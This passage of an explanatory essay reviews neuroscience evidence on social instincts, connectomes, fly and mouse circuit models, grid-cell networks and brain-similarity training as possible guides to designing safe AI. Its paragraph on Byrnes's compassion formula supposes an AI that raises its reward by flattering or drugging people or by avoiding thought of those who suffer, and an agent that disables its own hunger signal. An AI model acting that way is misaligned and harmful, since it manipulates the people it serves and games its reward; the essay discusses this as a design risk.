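3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly pays less attention to its own body. If the cortex then represents a feeling, the steering subsystem treats it as the other person's feeling.
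4. Another signal marks the person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant.
5. The brain's level of arousal, which reflects how much is at stake, makes the reward stronger or weaker.

The last two steps amount roughly to this formula:

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose arousal is 1, friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and someone seems to be in pain, which counts as a pleasure of −0.5. If friendship is 0.8, the reward is 1 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, so the sight is unpleasant. If friendship is −0.8, the reward is +0.4, so the same circuit makes an enemy's suffering pleasant to see.

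Byrnes says the specific drives are the most speculative part of his proposal and "oversimplified at best". One finding in humans suggests the formula is too simple. In the Red Cross survey *People on War*, 65 percent of respondents in Afghanistan said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31 percent said they would not. Many may have been stating a moral rule rather than a feeling, and people do not always do what they say. But if the answers do reflect sympathy, either the sign does not flip for every enemy, or people stop seeing a fighter who surrenders as an enemy.

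### The missing details

Researchers know far more about the inputs to hunger than about the inputs to compassion. Hormones signal the body's energy supply to the AgRP neurons, and the sight of food silences them. For compassion, Byrnes can only guess that the signal for thinking of another person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He also leaves open how the brain decides who is a friend. Good experiences with a person probably help, but he expects many other innate circuits to contribute. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* proposes that it matters whether the other individual shares one's goals or competes for them, but neither account yet gives a designer a rule to program.

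More evidence suggests that innate drives can become attached to learned things. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers used light to activate the hunger neurons of fed mice in a particular place, then switched it off before the mice left. The mice later ate more in that place without any stimulation. Marblestone gives a more complex example from young songbirds, which learn by copying an older bird. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the remembered song, so a reward signal can depend on a learned standard. But a place and a song are much simpler than the idea that a friend has been treated unfairly. Marblestone supports Byrnes's general approach, though he says that Byrnes's hypotheses are not fully worked out and that testing them may take large brain-mapping projects.

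The reward is uncertain even for hunger. In 2015, Betley and colleagues concluded that activity in the hunger neurons is unpleasant, because mice avoided flavours and places paired with it. Chen and colleagues later concluded that this activity is positively reinforcing. The effect may depend on whether food is available. A designer who copied the drive would have to know whether the signal rewards eating or punishes hunger, because an agent punished for hunger might learn to disable the signal.

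Byrnes's formula for compassion has a similar weakness. Programmers could remove spite by setting friendship to a positive number for everyone, which would be easier than removing it from a human brain. But the reward would still depend on how pleased people appear to the AI. The AI could increase that reward by flattering or drugging people, or avoid unpleasant feelings by not thinking about those who suffer. Humans do some of this too, but an AI might have more power to do it.

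### How to test the proposal

Byrnes suggests that researchers find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its fibres go, and study each destination. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he also makes a prediction that researchers could test much more easily, on people. He expects people with weak arousal responses to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals, such as eye contact, would activate the circuit in them. During eye contact, the other person is usually thinking about them, so they would mostly learn to want admiration. He has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against his theory.

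Researchers could run a stricter test in rats. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He admits that a simpler drive could explain this. Perhaps rats make a certain squeak when they are happy, and other rats find the squeak rewarding.

Researchers could let a rat press a lever that relieves another rat's mild distress, and compare how it treats a cage-mate and a rival. On Byrnes's account, the rat should help its cage-mate and, if rats have the spiteful half of the circuit, work to prolong the rival's distress. He has found no evidence for or against rats doing this. If they do, researchers could then find the neurons that mark another rat as a friend and activate them while the rat watches its rival, which should make it start to help. If rats instead worked just as hard to hear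 a recorded happy squeak with no other rat present, the simpler explanation would be enough.

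## From circuit models to AI design

The mouse experiments identify cells that can start or stop a behaviour. To copy a social instinct into an AI, engineers would also need to know what the whole circuit computes, in enough detail to write it as a program. Neuroscientists have some of the materials for this, namely complete wiring maps of a few small brains and models that predict the activity of individual neurons.

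### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

It is hard to tell whether a method reveals how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, were connected. A simulation built from this map could run the original games and show the state of every transistor at every moment.

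Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started each one and ran it for ten simulated seconds. The researchers then disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
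|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors form simple parts, such as circuits that add two numbers, which any program can use. Disabling a transistor stops a game only if the game needs that transistor's part while it starts. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

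The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type, though the groups partly match roles such as storing a bit |
| Compare each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
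| Average the activity over a region, as fMRI does | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region predicts activity in another | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the method missed at least one obvious influence |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they do not explain how the chip processes information |

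None of the methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers, and moves on to the next.

A brain is not a processor, and Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains. But they argue that the chip should have been the easier case, since it is small, has one type of component, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) also defends checking a method on a system whose workings are known.

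The objection is stronger for some of the results than for others. A general-purpose chip runs games as software stored in memory, so it could not have contained a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Evolution can produce circuits that serve a single purpose, and the hunger neurons in the hypothalamus seem to belong to such a circuit. A brain can also lose a neuron without much harm, whereas disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 percent of cases. The chip results therefore show that these methods can mislead, but not how often they do so when applied to brains.

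Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip do only one thing, such as repeat the same sum. The same applies to experiments on social instincts. The galanin experiments are better evidence than a game failing to start after a transistor is removed, because researchers tested a neighbouring cell type for comparison. But if the galanin neurons served a more general purpose that parenting requires, researchers would find out only by testing other behaviours that need it.

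### The worm's wiring map

The first complete connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that researchers spent a decade on it, tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. Although the map covers only about 300 neurons, the worm is still not fully understood.

The map of the fly's wiring was useful. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a mathematical analysis of it that identified several circuits already known from experiments. Other researchers have used the worm's anatomy to limit the possible connections in models of its whole brain, which they then fitted to recordings of neural activity. They needed the recordings because they could not work out what the neurons do from the anatomy alone.

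One reason is that a count of synapses does not give the strength of a connection. For example, a neuron that excites itself might keep a fraction *w* of its activity from one moment to the next. If *w* is 0.5, a pulse of 1 fades to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. If *w* is 1, the activity stays at 1. The wiring map shows the same connection in both cases, although only the second circuit stores a lasting memory of the pulse.

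Kyllmann and Keesey list other things a connectome leaves out, including how excitable each neuron is, which chemicals are altering its behaviour, and what the animal is doing. A connectome also records one animal at one moment. Researchers have published only a handful of maps even for the worm, so they know little about how wiring varies with age, sex or experience. Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that connectomes are necessary for understanding a nervous system but not sufficient.

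### Adding a task to the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in some of the missing information by assuming that they knew what the circuit was for. They modelled the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome told them which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It did not tell them how strong a single synapse is or how quickly a neuron responds. They assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. The procedure was:

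1. Build a network with the measured wiring and provisional values for the unknown numbers.
2. Show it video clips.
3. Use a second, small network to read its activity and estimate how each part of the picture is moving. This network cannot detect motion by itself, because it sees the activity at only one instant.
4. Adjust the unknown numbers, and the small network, to reduce the error in the estimates, and repeat.

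The procedure used no recordings of neural activity, so Lappalainen and colleagues could test the model fairly against recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that estimated motion best. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more to brightening or to darkening. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, respond to movement in particular directions, while the cells that provide their input do not. The models made some mistakes, such as predicting the opposite of one cell type's actual response to brief flashes.

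The model needed both the wiring and training on the task to make good predictions. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening, but it predicted preferred directions poorly. Training on the task helped little when the researchers gave the model only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons.

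Even with both, the solution was not unique. In living flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward movement. Some of the 50 models reproduced this, others preferred downward movement, and a third group had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, so models that got the direction exactly wrong were on average only 0.4 percent worse at estimating motion. Recordings from T4c cells show which models have the correct direction, and those models are also right about two cell types that send input to T4c.

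Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in theory by training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the shared wiring is often not enough to make the two behave alike, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can be. Researchers can also use the theory to help choose which neurons to record. Lappalainen and colleagues found in simulations that wiring is more informative when connections are sparse. When each neuron connected to 10 percent of those it could reach, the typical correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85. At 80 percent it fell to 0.38, unless the map also included estimates of connection strength.

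The fly model is the best evidence in this field that a wiring map can reveal how a circuit works. But it depended on decades of research showing that the circuit detects motion, and on a task, estimating motion, that software can score automatically. To use the method on a circuit for compassion, researchers would need a task with an equally precise score for compassion. If they could define that score, alignment researchers would already have much of what they hoped to learn from the circuit.

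### Fly and mouse models in 2026

In 2024, researchers finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, another team published a map of a male's whole central nervous system. It has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*) and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Programmers could now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body, and within weeks they posted videos of simulated fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

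Most of these demonstrations show little about flies. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Some projects put a flexible learning system on top of the connectome, and that system could perform the task by itself.

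Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had made the same point with an experiment. Earlier in the year, the company Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated brain moving a simulated body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton and colleagues connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg muscles. The fly walked. Since worms have no legs, the walking must have come from the training rather than the wiring. A walking fly is therefore almost no evidence that a brain model is accurate, because the likelihood ratio is close to one. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it an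 embodied model.

Models that predict the activity of particular neurons are harder to explain away. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fly brain in which every neuron had the same properties and a single constant set the strength of all connections. When they switched on neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. Nobody had trained the model to do this, so the result must come from the wiring. A newer model from the Janelia research campus combines wiring, body and training. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), its builders connected each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord were active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies, and activating those neurons made the walking fly turn.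 The builders could find out how much of the resemblance comes from the wiring by training the same body with scrambled connections.

Research on mammals is much further behind. The mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as the fly's, and the human brain about 850,000 times as many. Kyllmann and Keesey list only partial connectomes for the mouse. The most detailed, from the MICrONS project, covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks that start from the wiring, positions and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in the MICrONS data. These networks did better at simple decision tasks than networks without these constraints. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues instead trained a model on recordings from mouse visual cortex, without a wiring map, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to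 new kinds of images. A model like this can replace some experiments on mice, but it is itself an artificial network that needs explaining.

Besides size, variation between individual brains is an obstacle too. Mineault points out that flies have very similar brains and that wiring determines much of what their neurons do, while much of the function of mammalian cortex comes from learning. A map of one person's cortex may therefore be a poor guide to another person's, even though a map of one fly's brain is a fair guide to other flies' brains. A map of one person's hypothalamus may be a better guide to another's if Byrnes is right that its circuits are mostly innate, but nobody has a complete map of a mammal's hypothalamus to test this on.

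### Networks that develop grid cells

Some researchers train an ordinary artificial network on a task that animals do, without using a brain map, then look for units that behave like neurons. If they find any, they argue that the brain's neurons probably developed that behavior because it helps with the task.

Grid cells are the best-known case. Each of these neurons, found in a region next to the hippocampus, fires when an animal reaches any of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Banino and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and direction, which is called path integration. In one layer, 129 of 512 units (25 percent) fired in grid-like patterns. An agent that used this network navigated mazes well and took shortcuts when they opened up. The result seemed to show that any system that learns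 to navigate will tend to develop grid cells.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested whether networks trained to track position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Nearly 90 percent learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those developed grid-like activity, even when a single grid-like unit was enough to count. Networks can therefore learn to track position without grid cells.

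Whether grid cells appeared depended largely on what the modellers trained the network to output. Banino and colleagues and later groups trained theirs to predict the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire at one location, rather than to report the rat's coordinates. Grid cells emerged most readily when every place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. The modellers chose the width of this pattern, which also set the spacing of the grid. Real grid cells come in several distinct spacings, which these networks did not produce on their own.

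Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a mathematical theory of why such networks form grids, replied in *When and why grid cells appear in trained path integrators*. They argued that grids had appeared in exactly the conditions where their theory predicted them, so the phenomenon was not fragile. This is a fair objection to the 10 percent figure, which depends on how many unfavourable designs Schaeffer's group chose to include. But in making it, Sorscher's group concedes that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the theory fits the networks only loosely, and that modellers had in effect built the grids in through their choice of place cells.

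The theory may still be right about why some networks form grids. But finding grid cells in a network trained to navigate doesn't show that brains have grid cells because they navigate. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake with social behaviour. Suppose a network trained to cooperate developed units that responded to other people's emotions much as the insula does. Before concluding that cooperation produces empathy, researchers would need to vary the network's design and training targets, and check whether networks without such units cooperated just as well.

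### Scoring language models against brains

Researchers have also measured how closely language models resemble the brain. They give the same sentences to a model and to people in a scanner, then use part of the data to fit an equation that predicts each voxel's activity from the model's internal activations. They test the equation on the rest of the data and divide the correlation between predicted and actual activity by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the scans. If a model's correlation is 0.24 and the highest possible is 0.32, the model scores 75 percent.

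In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models scored close to 100 percent on one fMRI data set. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher. Even untrained models did surprisingly well. Some researchers took these results as a sign that language models and brains work by the same principles.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found simpler explanations. Blood flow changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. The earlier analysis had split sentences at random between the training and test data, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often landed in different sets. With that split, a feature that recorded only how close together two sentences came did better than the language models. When Feghhi's team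 kept whole passages together, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for the success of untrained models. Those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for much of what the trained models predicted, and context and sentence structure added only a little.

If a model and a brain both respond to sentence length, their match score will rise even if they have nothing else in common. Shared information about word meanings could likewise explain why the German-to-English translation model matched the brain as well as next-word predictors did.

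Some similarity remains under stricter tests. In *From Language to Cognition*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. Similarity to the brain's language areas rose mainly as the models learned the rules of language, and was less closely linked to their later gains in reasoning and world knowledge. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like once the researchers accounted for the extra activations available to fit the brain data. These scores are a poor safety test because a model could match the language areas well by learning grammar, whatever its goals.

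### Training AI on brain recordings

Other proposals make brain similarity part of training. One aim of the NeuroAI roadmap described in the first section is to give AI the robustness of human perception. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives an example of a program that lacks this robustness. The program correctly labels a photo of a dog as a chihuahua, but confidently calls it a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice.

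To train a network on brain data, researchers record how neurons respond to a set of images and add a term to the network's usual error score. In one version, if the neurons' responses to images of a cat and a dog have a similarity of 0.8 and the network's activations for the same pair have a similarity of 0.5, the added penalty is (0.8 − 0.5)², or 0.09. The network then learns to label images correctly and to group them as the brain does.

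Zhe Li and colleagues did this in 2019 with recordings from mouse visual cortex, and the network coped better with noisy images and deliberate attacks. Joel Dapello and colleagues (2023) used recordings from a higher visual area in macaques. The networks became harder to fool, and their pattern of mistakes became more like people's. These results best support the proposal because they show improved behaviour, not just a higher similarity score.

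But it is not clear that individual neurons are the source of robustness. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues, including Dapello, designed small changes to images that would disturb individual neurons in the macaque visual system. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of artificial networks trained to resist attacks. People may be hard to fool because of how the brain combines many such neurons, in which case copying the responses of one area would miss part of the cause. Engineers can also train a network on attacked images without using brain data, so training with brain data has to work better than that method, not just better than no robustness training.

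Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva (2025) fine-tuned speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The models then relied less on the raw sound when predicting brain activity, and improved at tasks that depend on meaning. The speech models started out weak at meaning, so the scans could supply information they lacked. A language model trained on text starts with far more knowledge of meaning.

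The amount of data is another limit. At 150 words a minute, a thousand hours of scans would cover 9 million words, a millionth of the 9 trillion a language model might be trained on. Brain recordings can therefore adjust a finished model but could hardly replace its training, unless each scan carried vastly more useful information than the words.

None of these experiments tried to transfer values, which would be harder. A researcher can check whether a network correctly names the object in an image, but a scan of someone reading about an injustice might reflect sympathy, anger, boredom or the length of the sentence, and a network trained to match the scan would learn all of these together. If the volunteer reacted less to the suffering of outsiders, the network would learn that prejudice too. Developers would have to decide which reactions to keep, and they could learn much of what they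 need for that decision by asking people what they think is right.

### From a circuit to a design

Even a model that reproduces every recording may not use the same algorithm as the brain. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same error score developed different internal structures. More importantly for safety, *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes how neurons with very different properties can behave identically in normal conditions but respond differently to the same disturbance. Two models of a compassion circuit might therefore match every experiment done with mice, but produce different behavior when an AI uses them in a situation no mouse has faced.

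A wiring map, like the dopamine recordings, also cannot easily distinguish innate rewards from learned ones, because a finished circuit shows little about how it formed. A strong connection from cells that recognise faces to cells that reward the animal might have grown only because faces usually came with food. If so, an engineer who copied it as an innate reward would be copying the result of one animal's experience, but leaving it out could discard a real drive if the connection is innate. Maps of several animals at different ages would help, since an innate connection should appear early and in every animal.

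Engineers can also change what they copy, so brain evidence is less binding, whether it suggests that a brain-like AI would be safe or dangerous. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, recommend redesigning language models after a theory of the cortex, with separate networks for predicting the world and for choosing actions. They hope this will make AI safer and easier to interpret, but as with self-other overlap, only tests on AI can show whether it does. Engineers could also leave a dangerous feature of a human circuit out of the copy. But each change weakens the argument for copying. If people are kind partly because they tire, forget and depend on one another, a tireless AI with the same reward circuit may behave differently.

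Partial models can still be useful. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly connectome to predict that three subtypes of Dm3 cells help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Seung made this prediction without a model of the whole brain or complete knowledge of the cells, and Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed it. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to speed up such research by producing better simulations and predictive models of neural circuits.

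A partial model of a social circuit could help engineers in a similar way. They might use it to rule out a proposed reward function that needs a signal the circuit never receives, or to learn that a drive responds to touch alone. Once the model is software, they can also run experiments that would be impossible in an animal, such as testing the model in a million unfamiliar situations or removing any part and then restoring it.

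Engineers could also work with several models at once. Lappalainen and colleagues kept 50 models that fitted the same wiring and task, and looked at where their predictions differed. Engineers could put each plausible version of a compassion circuit into a simple test agent and look for situations in which some agents help and others do not. Neuroscientists could then run the animal experiment that best distinguishes between those versions. If all the versions led to the same behaviour across a wide range of situations, engineers could make some use of the circuit without knowing which version the brain contains.
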